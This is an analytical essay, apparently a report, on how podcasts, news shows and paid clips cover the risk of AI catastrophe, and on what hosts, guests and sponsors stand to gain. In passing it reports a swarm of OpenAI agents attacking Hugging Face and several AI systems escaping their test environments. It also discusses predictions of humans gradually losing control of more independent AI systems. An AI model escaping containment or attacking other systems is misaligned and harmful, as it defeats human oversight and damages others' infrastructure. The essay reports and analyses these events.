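In his most technical question, which was also one of his best, he asked Amodei to suppose that a company had successfully given its AI human values, then put millions of copies to work online, where they would deal mostly with each other. How long would those values last? Amodei replied that the copies don't currently learn as they work, and their connection strengths, or weights, stay fixed after release. The copies meet a huge variety of situations, some of which may bring out bad behaviour, but the underlying model doesn't change. Systems that learned on the job would create new alignment problems, and he suggested that one way to keep AI safe might be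 to do without that kind of learning.

The answer was clear and reassuring, but fixed weights are less of a safeguard than they sound. An agent that keeps notes or reads messages from other agents can behave differently from one day to the next with the same weights. Many companies also want systems that learn on the job. If avoiding that would make AI safer, somebody has to persuade Anthropic's competitors to avoid it too.

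Douthat's deeper worry was that humans might give up control willingly. Amodei had told him that Anthropic doesn't know whether its models are conscious and is open to the possibility. Douthat asked how people would stay in charge of machines that seemed conscious and gave better advice than any human. Amodei hoped that AI could care about people and help them while leaving them free to run their own lives.

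Near the end, Douthat brought up the Richard Brautigan poem that gave Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* its title. In the poem, humans live among the animals while machines watch over them. Douthat thought this could just as easily describe humanity's defeat, and Amodei agreed that the good future and some of the bad ones might look very similar at first. A host who asked only for a p(doom) would have missed this, because nobody dies in the future Douthat described. Rogan later called a similar future his crazy hope.

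### Reporting the alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, news programmes had to explain why people inside AI companies were suddenly frightened. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Companies were warning that AI would soon improve itself, and Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing them of gambling with people's lives. Newton's site, Platformer, described existential risk as a former "fringe obsession" that everyone was now talking about.

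On 18 September, On the Media, a programme about journalism from the New York public radio station WNYC, spent about 20 of its 50 minutes on AI risk. According to WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, its host, Brooke Gladstone, interviewed Joshua Rothman, a *New Yorker* writer who had just published an article on whether AI can go rogue. They discussed two stories about AI, one that exaggerates its power and one that plays it down, and how believing either could lead people to misunderstand the technology. The rest of the programme covered companies that use Reddit to influence chatbots' answers, and research on how persuasive chatbots are.

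The same station's Brian Lehrer Show also relied on journalists. On WNYC's *AI Doomsday?*, Will Oremus of *The Atlantic* discussed the uproar, then Andrew Prokop of Vox discussed what governments could do to prevent a disaster. On The Daily, too, a host normally questions a Times reporter. When Hinton left Google in 2023, the show covered his warning by talking to Cade Metz, who had broken the story and interviewed him.

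A reporter can tell listeners things a guest has no reason to mention, such as who funds him and which of his colleagues disagree. That would have helped Bartlett's audience, who heard that Google had silenced Hinton. Reporters can also bring in people who would never share a studio. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, treats the argument as a contest among many factions. Its illustration includes Hinton and Amodei, but also Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

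But a reporter usually can't defend an argument as well as someone who has spent years on it. Rothman could describe what Yudkowsky believes about evolution, but only Yudkowsky could answer Klein's objection to it. A discussion of competing stories can also turn into one about the storytellers' motives and mistakes, until nobody is asking whether the warning is true. Brumfiel, a science reporter at NPR, avoided this by asking directly whether AI could wipe out humanity and, if so, how.

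The claim that both sides are getting AI wrong also needs evidence, like any other claim about AI, even though it sounds careful. If AI really does have a one in five chance of killing everyone within a decade, the people who say so are not exaggerating, and a more moderate position is mistaken.

That same week, on 16 September, Roose and Newton announced that they were leaving the Times to start Machine Gods, a show about AI, with NPR. NPR (2026) said the show would appear twice a week from October and reach member radio stations in early 2027. Newton said in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) that one attraction was radio's reach among people who help make policy in Washington.

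Newton and Roose call their approach "AI realism". Roose said they were journalists, not doomers or accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible). The weakness of this approach is that it rules out the extremes in advance. Their choice of guests is more promising. The second episode featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). Listeners heard one side of an employment dispute, but from people who had seen the company's work up close.

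### Too credulous, or too amused?

Critics disagree about what is wrong with these shows. Some say that respected journalists make speculation sound like established fact. Long (2025), a former fan of Hard Fork, found it increasingly hard to listen to because the hosts had become so uncritical about both the promises and the dangers of AI. In July 2025 the show played a few voice notes from critics, including the technology writer Brian Merchant. The hosts deserve credit for airing them, though a full interview would have been much better.

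Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* objects to an article in which Newton attacked AI sceptics. It argues that journalists tend to leave out the industry's critics until the harm is too obvious to ignore, while the industry promotes critics of its own who distract from the real causes. Hard Fork regularly interviewed executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newton says that he and Roose questioned them about safety from the beginning, but he admits he still fears that the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried would have come on and "beguiled us" if the show had started a little earlier.

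The complaint about access is a good one, because a show that depends on executives coming back has a reason to be polite to them. The complaint about speculation has held up poorly where it assumed that language models would never amount to much. Newton took them seriously from late 2022, and events have supported him. That doesn't make the extinction argument right, but a journalist who had ignored it as industry hype would have been badly prepared for September 2026.

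People who accept the warning have the opposite complaint, that newspaper podcasts treat it as a curiosity. Hard Fork's first producer had a rule that listeners should always hear someone laugh before the theme music, which is an odd way to introduce an interview about human extinction. Yudkowsky's episode also covered the iPhone. On another episode, Newton called Yudkowsky's session the most memorable at a Berkeley conference and introduced him as the original doomer. Douthat's phrase "herald of the apocalypse" is funny, but it also invites the audience to group Kokotajlo with people who expect the Rapture.

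The jokes probably do less damage than that suggests. They make a frightening subject bearable, and Douthat's questions after his introduction were serious. The bigger difficulty is that a weekly show moves on to the next guest, while a newspaper that believed there was a real chance of extinction within a few years would presumably cover little else. Roose and Newton's defence is that journalism that offers only panic leaves people feeling hopeless. They may be right about that, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is smaller.

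### What the hosts disclose

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI without permission. Roose routinely mentioned the lawsuit when Hard Fork discussed AI, and Newton mentioned that his partner worked at Anthropic. Newton and his partner are now engaged, and Newton discloses the relationship at the top of his columns.

The paper also has a commercial tie to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. In May 2025 it agreed to license its work to Amazon for use in AI products. By 2026 Roose had a personal interest as well, because people who are worried about superintelligence are more likely to buy his book about the race to build it, which came out on 6 October, three weeks after he announced the new show.

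None of these interests clearly favours alarm or calm. The lawsuit gives the Times a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but a story about extinction would not help its case. Newton's engagement might make him kinder to Anthropic, which both sells AI and warns about it. The disclosures are most useful for comparing how a host treats rival companies. A listener who knows about Newton's fiancé can check whether Anthropic's executives get easier questions than OpenAI's. Hard Fork interviewed both often enough to make the comparison.

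## How do guests get onto these shows, and who benefits?

Newton discloses his own ties. Listeners usually learn much less about how a guest got the invitation or what guests and hosts hope to gain.

### Routes to an invitation

Hosts sometimes invite guests because they are curious, as Adams and Hoffman were after ChatGPT came out. Earlier guests also recommend people. Yudkowsky, for example, referred Bankless to two of his own critics. That was generous of him and good for the show, because a guest who suggests only friends can leave a show interviewing people from the same small group.

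Asking for an invitation seems to work less well. In a post about pitches, The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter whose author also hosts a podcast, advises chief executives not to recommend themselves or have their marketing staff do it. He ignores such messages but may listen when many people tell him about the same person. He also suggests they publish their ideas first, because he finds nothing when he looks up what they have written on the subject they are pitching. The best-known AI guests rarely have this problem. Kokotajlo had a detailed scenario to discuss with Patel, and Yudkowsky had been publishing his arguments for about twenty years.

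A new book gives producers a reason to invite its author now rather than next year. *The Booker's Phone*, an account of the British publicity business by the podcast site PlayPodcasts, describes how publicists plan a guest's tour about four months ahead and decide which show to call first. A politician with a memoir might appear on three political podcasts around publication day. The basic method is ordinary book publicity, though the site has an interest in making it sound secretive.

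The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed much the same schedule. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares of MIRI, announced the book in May 2025, four months before it came out, and asked supporters to preorder it. Preorders encourage shops to stock a book and help it onto bestseller lists. Yudkowsky appeared on Hard Fork in the week before publication, and he and Soares talked to Sam Harris on Making Sense when the book came out. Klein and Williamson each interviewed Yudkowsky the following month.

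Yudkowsky had made the core of his argument on Bankless two and a half years earlier, so the book was mainly what was new. Someone who heard him on several shows that autumn might have thought the hosts had each discovered an urgent problem independently, when they were partly responding to the same publication date. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, which shows that the campaign sold copies, but Yudkowsky wanted a treaty, and sales are only weak evidence of progress towards one.

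### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had no book, but on the evening of 8 September 2026 the 27-year-old announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that his post had over 115 million views by the next evening. By 13 September the thread had 169 million, which was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received, by paddo's (2026) calculation in *I Agree With Jacob*. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read all seven of Coxon's posts.

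Coxon had planned at least some of the publicity. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Interviews with Axios, *Wired* and *Time* followed almost at once. He also spoke to the television presenter Anderson Cooper, in an interview covered by TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). CBS News interviewed him too and put an extended version online. News organisations like these can publish an interview within hours, while long podcasts usually take more time to arrange and record.

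Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners later. That sounds milder than saying the company is behaving irresponsibly. The two statements are consistent if he thinks that joining the race is itself irresponsible, and a host with two hours could have asked him whether he does.

On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but that its sources said DEY., a publicity firm with many prominent safety advocates among its clients, was booking his interviews. One source also said the firm had booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of Pirate Wires' X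 announcement, posted on the conservative forum Free Republic. The post doesn't name the sources or include a reply from Coxon or DEY., so the claim remains an allegation.

Even if this is true, it doesn't show that Coxon was insincere. Someone who becomes famous overnight needs help with interview requests, and the companies he criticised have departments for that. The firm's interview bookings alone can't have produced the enormous response. Coxon told *Wired* that the response was mostly due to timing, because several AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. Pearl was astonished by the reaction, since Coxon had revealed no secrets.

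If he denied having help while DEY. was booking him, he misled people. But he might have told the truth and accepted help later, so the dates matter. The claim about Soares is more serious because it suggests the firm knew the resignation was coming. Even if it did, it may have had no part in the decision to resign, since publicists who hear of a big story in advance naturally offer clients who can comment on it.

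The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence of his sincerity. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. However, he still holds shares in OpenAI. Those might rise if frightening statements make AI companies look powerful and attract investors, as some critics believe, but they will probably fall if the statements lead to strict regulation. He could also benefit from being much better known, since he has talked about becoming an independent commentator.

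None of this settles whether he is right about AI, but the responses from inside Anthropic are better evidence of whether he described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed that staff think AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". Paddo's summary gives this as "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Their belief in the danger may be mistaken, but it didn't come from a publicity firm.

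### What lab leaders gain

An executive quoted in a newspaper article may get three sentences, followed by a critic's reply. The reporter can also check documents and call former employees. On a long podcast, the executive can explain a whole strategy, and most of the audience will hear no reply. Much of Fridman's five-hour episode on Anthropic was informative, but a company would normally have to pay for that much uninterrupted attention.

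These interviews also help companies by letting customers, investors and potential engineering hires hear what a chief executive is like. Listeners may come to trust someone who seems thoughtful for three hours, but they learn little about what the company will do when safety becomes expensive. Even saying that AI might kill everyone can help a chief executive, because it can make them seem unusually candid.

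Long interviews carry risks for the executive too. Altman made an admission to Fridman about OpenAI's board that he probably wouldn't have put in a press release. The interviews also leave a public record, so anyone can compare what Altman said in 2023 about losing control of AI with what he said a year later. Hosts could make much more use of these records. If they don't, an executive can give a different answer on each show and never have to explain the change.

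### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live show on which the entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays interview technology executives for three hours every weekday. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) reports that some people mistook the news for a late April Fools' joke. Both hosts joined OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026).

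OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for TBPN, but PPC Land puts the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The show had only 58,000 YouTube subscribers, though it was also on several other platforms. Net Influencer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and more than $30 million expected in 2026. If the price was $200 million, OpenAI paid about 40 times the 2025 figure or almost seven times the 2026 one. That is a lot for a small audience, but TBPN's viewers include many of the people who start, fund and work for technology companies, and its guests had included Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

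OpenAI was open about wanting influence. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described the purchase of TBPN as "accelerating the global conversation around AI" and included a message to staff from Fidji Simo, a senior executive, praising the show's ability to bring influential people together. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* reports that Simo promised TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. Altman called TBPN his favourite technology show and wrote that he didn't expect its hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

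The promise has some value because viewers can now hold OpenAI to it. But according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026), the show reports to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. His job includes OpenAI's dealings with governments, so the hosts answer to someone with a direct interest in how people talk about regulating AI. Bloomberg adds that neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if Lehane objected to a guest. Because the hosts know OpenAI pays them, the company can also influence the show without giving orders.

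TBPN may not sound very different under OpenAI. PPC Land's main criticism is that the show grew by being friendly to executives and deliberately avoiding adversarial journalism. If so, OpenAI bought a show that already suited it. A long interview with someone like Coxon, or with the safety researchers OpenAI fired, would test the show's independence better than the occasional joke about Altman.

Some companies make podcasts under their own names. Google DeepMind has one, OpenAI already had one, and the investment firm a16z has a network of them. These are less likely to mislead listeners, who can see who made them. TBPN kept its own name, so a newcomer who finds an excerpt might not realise that OpenAI owns the show.

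### How hosts make money

Advertising gives hosts a reason to want large audiences. If a sponsor paid $20 per thousand views, one advertisement in Bartlett's interview with Hinton, which had 9.21 million views by late August 2025, would bring in about $184,000. The same advertisement in the first Bankless interview with Yudkowsky, at 294,537 views, would bring in about $5,900. Real contracts are more complicated, but the difference helps explain why Bartlett's team puts the most frightening words in capitals.

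TBPN made its money from advertisers who particularly wanted to reach its small audience. A show like that needs famous executives to keep coming back, which gives its hosts a reason to be polite, while a show that depends on millions of casual viewers has more reason to exaggerate. Neither incentive determines what a host says. Patel has a specialist audience and still asks difficult questions, and Rogan can be both alarming and polite in the same episode.

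Sponsors may have a stake in the subject. Google was advertising Gemini on TBPN when OpenAI bought the show. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has sponsored Rogan. Jane Street, which sponsors Patel, bought shares in Anthropic in 2024 when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake. Hosts read out the advertisements, so listeners know who the sponsors are, but not necessarily what those companies own.

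Hosts' investments are harder to spot. Adams and Hoffman own cryptocurrency, and Bankless links to a public list of their interests. Those holdings gave them no obvious reason to frighten people about AI, though they sold collectibles of the Yudkowsky episode. Patel has a stake in Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's company, which aims to help automate work. His stake matters most when he and his guests discuss how soon AI will replace workers, because the company's value depends on how soon that happens.

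Bartlett invests in start-ups. In August 2024, Britain's advertising regulator banned Facebook advertisements in which he praised Huel, a maker of meal replacements, and Zoe, a nutrition company, because they didn't mention that he was a director of Huel and an investor in Zoe. The case gives listeners reason not to assume that a host will disclose financial interests, although the advertisements weren't podcast episodes and had nothing to do with AI.

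### Money from advocates

Safety groups spend money on publicity too. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funds people who make videos and podcasts about AI risk. 80,000 Hours pays for its podcast with donations, and much of that money comes from philanthropists who want more people to work on AI risk. Many advocates have no profit to protect, as they often point out, but they do have salaries, reputations and a cause. A host funded by grants may avoid inviting sceptics, just as a host funded by advertising may avoid upsetting executives.

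Pirate Wires argued that the public should know who was behind Coxon, given his influence on the debate about regulation. That is reasonable, and the same standard applies to Pirate Wires. Its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, which has invested in OpenAI. The story about DEY. could still be true despite his job, as could Coxon's warning despite a publicist's help.

Paying to book an interview still buys less control than employing the hosts. A firm that books an interview can recommend a guest and help them prepare, but the host asks the questions. OpenAI employs TBPN's hosts, so its promise of independence needs closer checking than a booking does. In simpler cases, hosts could say in one sentence who proposed the guest and whether either of them has money at stake. At the start of an interview about AI and jobs for Platformer, Newton said, "My fiancé works at Anthropic."

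## What happens when interviews are cut into clips?

Newton mentioned his fiancé's job at the start of the interview, so someone who sees only a 45-second excerpt on TikTok probably won't hear about it. For some shows, clips are how most people encounter the hosts. An average TBPN episode gets roughly 7,000 views, while an average clip gets about 257,000, according to Prof G Media's *The Clip Economy*. Ed Elson, the podcast host who wrote the piece, thinks OpenAI bought TBPN for its clips.

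### How a moment becomes a clip

An editor finds a remark that makes sense by itself, cuts what comes before and after it, and crops the picture to fit a phone held upright. The editor then adds captions for people watching with the sound off, and a title that identifies the speaker and gives viewers a reason to care.

Software now does much of the searching for clips. AutoClip, which sells such a program, says in *How to Clip Podcasts Into Viral Shorts* that the best material is a blunt remark, a real disagreement or a surprising figure. Lex Fridman's guests are harder to clip because their best lines usually sit inside answers of 90 to 180 seconds, according to AutoClip's *How to Clip Lex Fridman Podcast for YouTube Shorts and TikTok*. The program uses only 60 seconds of context by default, so the company advises users to raise that to 120.

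AutoClip's *Podcast Clipping in 2026* estimates that a three-hour Rogan episode contains 8 to 15 moments worth cutting. If each clip lasted a minute, someone who watched them all would see about 4 to 8% of the conversation.

Many shows make their own clips, and Fridman runs separate YouTube channels for his. Patel once offered more than $100,000 a year for an editor who could make "extremely compelling short form" out of his interviews. At many British podcasts, one or two junior producers mark promising moments during the recording and edit them afterwards, according to Play Podcasts' *Cut for the Algorithm*. Fans also post excerpts, and news sites do much the same when they build a headline around one sentence. The largest numbers come from people who make clips for money.

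### Paid by the view

A show or company announces a campaign on a website and pays freelancers, called clippers, for every thousand views of the clips they cut from the recording and post. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) reports that Polymarket, a betting site, offered 50 cents per thousand views, an agency offered $1 for clips of baseball games, and an AI start-up offered $25 for clips about its product. Polymarket had budgeted $70,000, enough for 140 million views.

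In one campaign for the streamer Adin Ross, 520 clippers made 11,000 videos that drew 430 million views in total, according to offlineonline's *Nothing is real*. That is about 39,000 views per video. At the agency's usual rate of $50 per 100,000 views, an average video would earn about $20, and the whole campaign would cost about $215,000. To make a living this way, a clipper would have to post many videos or have a few that draw far more views than average.

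Emrah Bayraktar, a 25-year-old from Antwerp, runs a network of 40,000 clippers. He told Michigan Public that their average age was between 16 and 24. The most successful run hundreds of accounts each and can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to AdExchanger (2026).

Suppose a clipper cuts two clips from Hinton's interview with Bartlett. In the first, Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% and calls that a gut feeling. In the second, he says people are "toast", but the clip leaves out that he thinks this when he is slightly depressed. If the first gets 20,000 views and the second gets 200,000, then at 50 cents per thousand views the careful clip earns $10 and the misleading one earns $100. The clipper can end up promoting the misleading version without meaning to mislead anyone, or even watching the whole interview, if he posts both on several accounts and makes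 more of whatever does well.

Payment per view also gives Bayraktar no reason to send people to the full episode, because he only needs them to play the clip. He used to earn a commission when someone bought a product through his link, so he needed viewers to do something after watching.

Viewers often can't tell who is paying for a clip. In April 2026, a website run by the YouTube star MrBeast carried a campaign for clips of Rogan discussing AI with his guests. Longreads (2026), summarising an investigation by Mia Sato of *The Verge*, attributes the campaign to Perplexity, which sponsors Rogan's show. Perplexity denied launching it, and Sato wrote in *Who's paying for these Perplexity ads?* that nobody could tell her who was responsible.

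### Karpathy's decade

The clearest example of how cutting affects an AI interview involved no payment. In October 2025 Patel spent almost two and a half hours interviewing Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Two remarks from the interview spread widely.

Near the start of *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, according to the transcript Patel published, Patel asked why Karpathy spoke of the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. Karpathy said that by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said existing systems couldn't do that job because they couldn't remember what people told them, use a computer properly or think well enough, and that fixing all of this would take about ten years. Patel asked why it wouldn't take one year, or fifty. Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition from about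 15 years of watching predictions come true or fail.

The other remark came 36 minutes in, during a discussion of code. Karpathy had just written a small, complete version of a ChatGPT-like system, and AI tools had been little help because his code was unusual and they kept suggesting more conventional code. He complained that the industry was pretending "this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." A few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

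Karpathy then posted a clarification on X, which Willison (2025) called an "essay length tweet" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

| What spread | What he told Patel | What he wrote afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is a decade away | Agents that can do an employee's job will take about ten years, going by intuition. He already uses early agents every day. | Ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He is gloomier than people at San Francisco AI parties but more optimistic than the growing number of sceptics. |
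| AI agents are "slop" | Coding tools did badly on an unusual project, and companies are overselling them. The models are also amazing. | Companies are building tools for agents more capable than today's. Done badly, this could leave "mountains of slop" in the world's software. |

The excerpts were real. Karpathy did think agents were overrated, and Patel himself put the decade in the episode's title. But the excerpts left out the only comparison that makes ten years sound slow. Karpathy wrote that his forecast was five to ten times more pessimistic than what people said at those parties, which means they expected AGI in one or two years.

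The Economic Times' *AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025) combined the two remarks in its headline. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted both "slop" and "amazing", but so far apart that readers couldn't tell the cofounder had said them almost together. She also reported his clarification that he thought ten years was bullish, but quoted only the pessimistic half of the comparison he made in it.

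The same thing happened to John Coogan of TBPN. Roytburg quoted him as writing that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". In the full post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Coogan had just joked that investors should switch to food, water, shelter and guns and then said it obviously wasn't that bad.

The most serious loss was Karpathy's prediction to Patel that people would probably lose control and understanding of AI gradually, as competing systems became more independent. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, notes that Karpathy offered no way to prevent this. People shared the interview as good news for anyone worried about AI, although Karpathy expected roughly what worried them. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position, since ten years might not be long enough to prepare.

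Karpathy changed his mind about the tools. Two months later he described agents as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. By June 2026 Karpathy felt that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap", in a post quoted by Willison. Yet in his summary, Wiblin still writes that Karpathy "called AI agents 'slop'" in October, without mentioning the unusual project. A clip can keep circulating after its speaker has changed his mind, and it usually doesn't show the date of the remark.

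### What survives and what doesn't

A numerical estimate fits easily in a clip. Musk's estimate of a 20% chance of annihilation takes a few seconds to say, and it sounds like a measurement. Explaining the period it covers and the reasoning behind it takes much longer, and guests often leave out such details even in three-hour interviews.

Dates spread well in clips for the same reason. The year in the title of AI 2027 spread much further than the explanation that the report described one plausible scenario, or the news that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2029.

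A clip is most likely to explain something if it uses a comparison. Hinton's tiger cub and Russell's gorillas each fit into half a minute, and the gorilla comparison conveys a real part of the argument. Russell's proposal for machines that stay uncertain about what people want takes too long to explain in a clip, so viewers are likely to hear the problem he describes without his solution.

Admissions of risk may make the strongest clips. When Altman told Fridman there was some chance of AI killing everyone, the statement mattered because he was the head of OpenAI. A caption with his name and job gives viewers that context, but not his reasons for continuing to develop AI.

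Clips are most likely to lose the conditions attached to a claim, which are often its main point. Christiano told Patel there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and he was arguing that companies should slow down. Without the condition, superintelligence sounds impossible to prevent, and a viewer who believes that has less reason to ask politicians to act.

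The steps of the argument are also hard to fit into a clip. Yudkowsky spent 52 minutes on them with Fridman, and some listeners were still confused. Someone who hears only the conclusion has to guess the steps that lead to it, and will probably imagine something like the plot of *The Terminator*.

Clips also leave out sceptics' reasoning. Huang's "complete nonsense" works well as a clip, but LeCun's calculation about how much a four-year-old sees does not. Clipping therefore doesn't consistently favour alarm or calm. It makes people on both sides sound surer than they were. Surprising clips also spread more, which is why an OpenAI founder disparaging AI spread as well as an AI pioneer regretting it.

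A longer excerpt avoids some of this. Bartlett's show re-released about 27 minutes of its interview with Yampolskiy, roughly a third of the original, as a "Most Replayed Moment". Unlike a one-minute clip, that is long enough for Yampolskiy to give reasons and for Bartlett to question them. But it still leaves out about an hour, and selecting by replays doesn't necessarily keep the parts people most need to hear. People may replay a passage because it startled them, because they didn't follow it, or because a friend sent them a link.

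### How many people go on to the full episode?

The usual defence of clips is that they reach people who wouldn't otherwise sit through a three-hour interview, and that some of them go on to do so. Clips do reach people who aren't looking for them. A lawyer writing in Loeb's *What is clipping and how is it changing social media* (2025) kept seeing Rogan on Instagram without ever having listened to his show or searched for his name.

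The best figures on what happens next come from Sounds Profitable, a trade association for podcasting, which surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in 2026. Among podcast listeners, 89% watch clips at least sometimes. Webster (2026), in *The Podcast Atlas, Part 3*, reports how often clip viewers say they go further:

| How often | Clips get them to play an episode | Clips turn them into regular listeners |
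| --- | --- | --- |
| Often or always | 30% | 33% |
| At least sometimes | 81% | 84% |

Webster warns readers not to treat the bottom row as a conversion rate, because most of those people answered "sometimes". *73% of Podcast Listeners Would Follow Creators Across Formats* (2026), an earlier press release from his association, Sounds Profitable, reported that "84% of clip consumers become regular listeners" and included the qualifier "at least sometimes" only further down.

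Even the 30% is a share of people, not of clips. Someone who watches 300 clips in a month and plays three episodes because of them could truthfully answer "sometimes", although 99% of the clips didn't lead them to an episode. Judging by TBPN's numbers, the rate per clip can be very low. If all 7,000 viewers of an average episode had come from a single average clip, fewer than 3 in every 100 views of that clip would have led to the episode. The survey also relies on people's memory of their habits. It covers only podcast listeners, so it can't show how often a clip brings in someone who never listens to podcasts.

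Clips can be worthwhile even if few viewers go on to a long interview. If 1% of a million clip views led to one, that would be up to 10,000 plays, more than TBPN's average episode gets.

The other 99% matter as well. Steve Goldstein, who teaches at New York University, writes in *The Clip Economy is Eating Everything* that many of his students watch three or four clips from a podcast, assume those were the most important moments, and see no need for the rest. A clip has to be worth watching by itself for these viewers. Those who see only Russell's gorilla clip learn that a leading computer scientist is worried, and roughly why, but those who saw only Karpathy's "slop" clip understood his views less well than people who saw nothing.

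### Clips made to persuade

Campaigners deliberately make clips. Donald Trump and Kamala Harris both hired people to do it during the 2024 presidential election, according to Prof G Media. The campaign group ControlAI posts captioned excerpts of researchers and executives describing the danger of AI. The investment firm a16z, which wants AI development to go ahead, uses long conversations as material for shareable excerpts. Its *Why nerds are more clippable* calls this sequence of a long conversation followed by clips "the essential atomic unit of media now".

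An advocacy group has different incentives from a teenager paid by the view. It wants people to believe something and perhaps write to a politician, so it can keep a speaker's condition in a clip even if fewer people watch. But it also has a reason to pick only quotations that help its case. A clip of Altman's 2023 admission and a 2024 clip in which he says that losing control of AI isn't his top worry are both accurate, but a group that shows either one without the year misleads its audience about what he thinks now.

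Putting the date on the screen would fix that, and adding the episode's title would help people find the rest. Webster found that 43% of viewers recognise that a clip comes from a full episode because a title on the screen tells them, and the same share because the creator mentions it. Guests can also protect themselves by putting the condition first, since "If nobody slows down, one in three" is harder to cut badly than "One in three, if nobody slows down."

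## Do these interviews change what listeners think?

Someone can watch a clip of Christiano's forecast without believing it, or believe it and do nothing. It is easy to confuse reach (how many people an interview gets to), attention (how long they spend on it), belief (whether they change their minds) and action (whether they then do something, such as write to a politician or change careers).

Reach and attention are fairly easy to measure, but nobody has published an experiment on whether a podcast interview about AI risk changes listeners' beliefs. The best evidence therefore comes from similar cases, such as a public talk, news headlines and online videos about politics.

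### Reach and attention

Campaigners want to appear on other people's shows because few people watch their own. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video that the group paid a popular creator to make in 2025 got 1.6 million.

One measure of attention is viewer-minutes, the number of views multiplied by the average number of minutes watched. Suppose an interview gets 10 million views and people watch 45 minutes on average, while clips from it get 50 million views of half a minute each. The interview then has 450 million viewer-minutes and the clips have 25 million, so the interview gets 18 times as much attention with one-fifth of the views.

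An average of 45 minutes may be too high. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the AI interview show The Inside View, says people watch about 12% of his most popular episodes. For a two-hour interview, that would be about 14 minutes, or 144 million viewer-minutes in the example, still almost six times as many as the clips.

The average viewing time also doesn't show how many people kept watching. If one viewer in ten watches a whole two-hour interview and the others leave after two and a half minutes, the average is also about 14 minutes, but most viewers have heard little more than the introduction.

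### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos to help donors decide what to fund. It multiplies viewer-minutes by three weights and divides the result by each channel's cost.

- **Audience.** A random member of the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or talent counts for more. Most audiences score between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
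- **Fidelity.** This is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Rob Miles, which counts as 1.
- **Message.** This runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite.

If viewers watch a third of an hour-long interview on average, 100,000 views amount to 2 million viewer-minutes. The interview show Cognitive Revolution scored 6 for audience and 0.5 for fidelity. With those weights and a message weight of 1, the interview's weighted total would be 6 million.

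Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and channels that earn money did best, and long podcasts and very short videos did worse. Cognitive Revolution scored among the highest, mainly because it has sponsors. It cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, and Abramovitch and Chen counted only the difference of about $250,000, which tripled its score.

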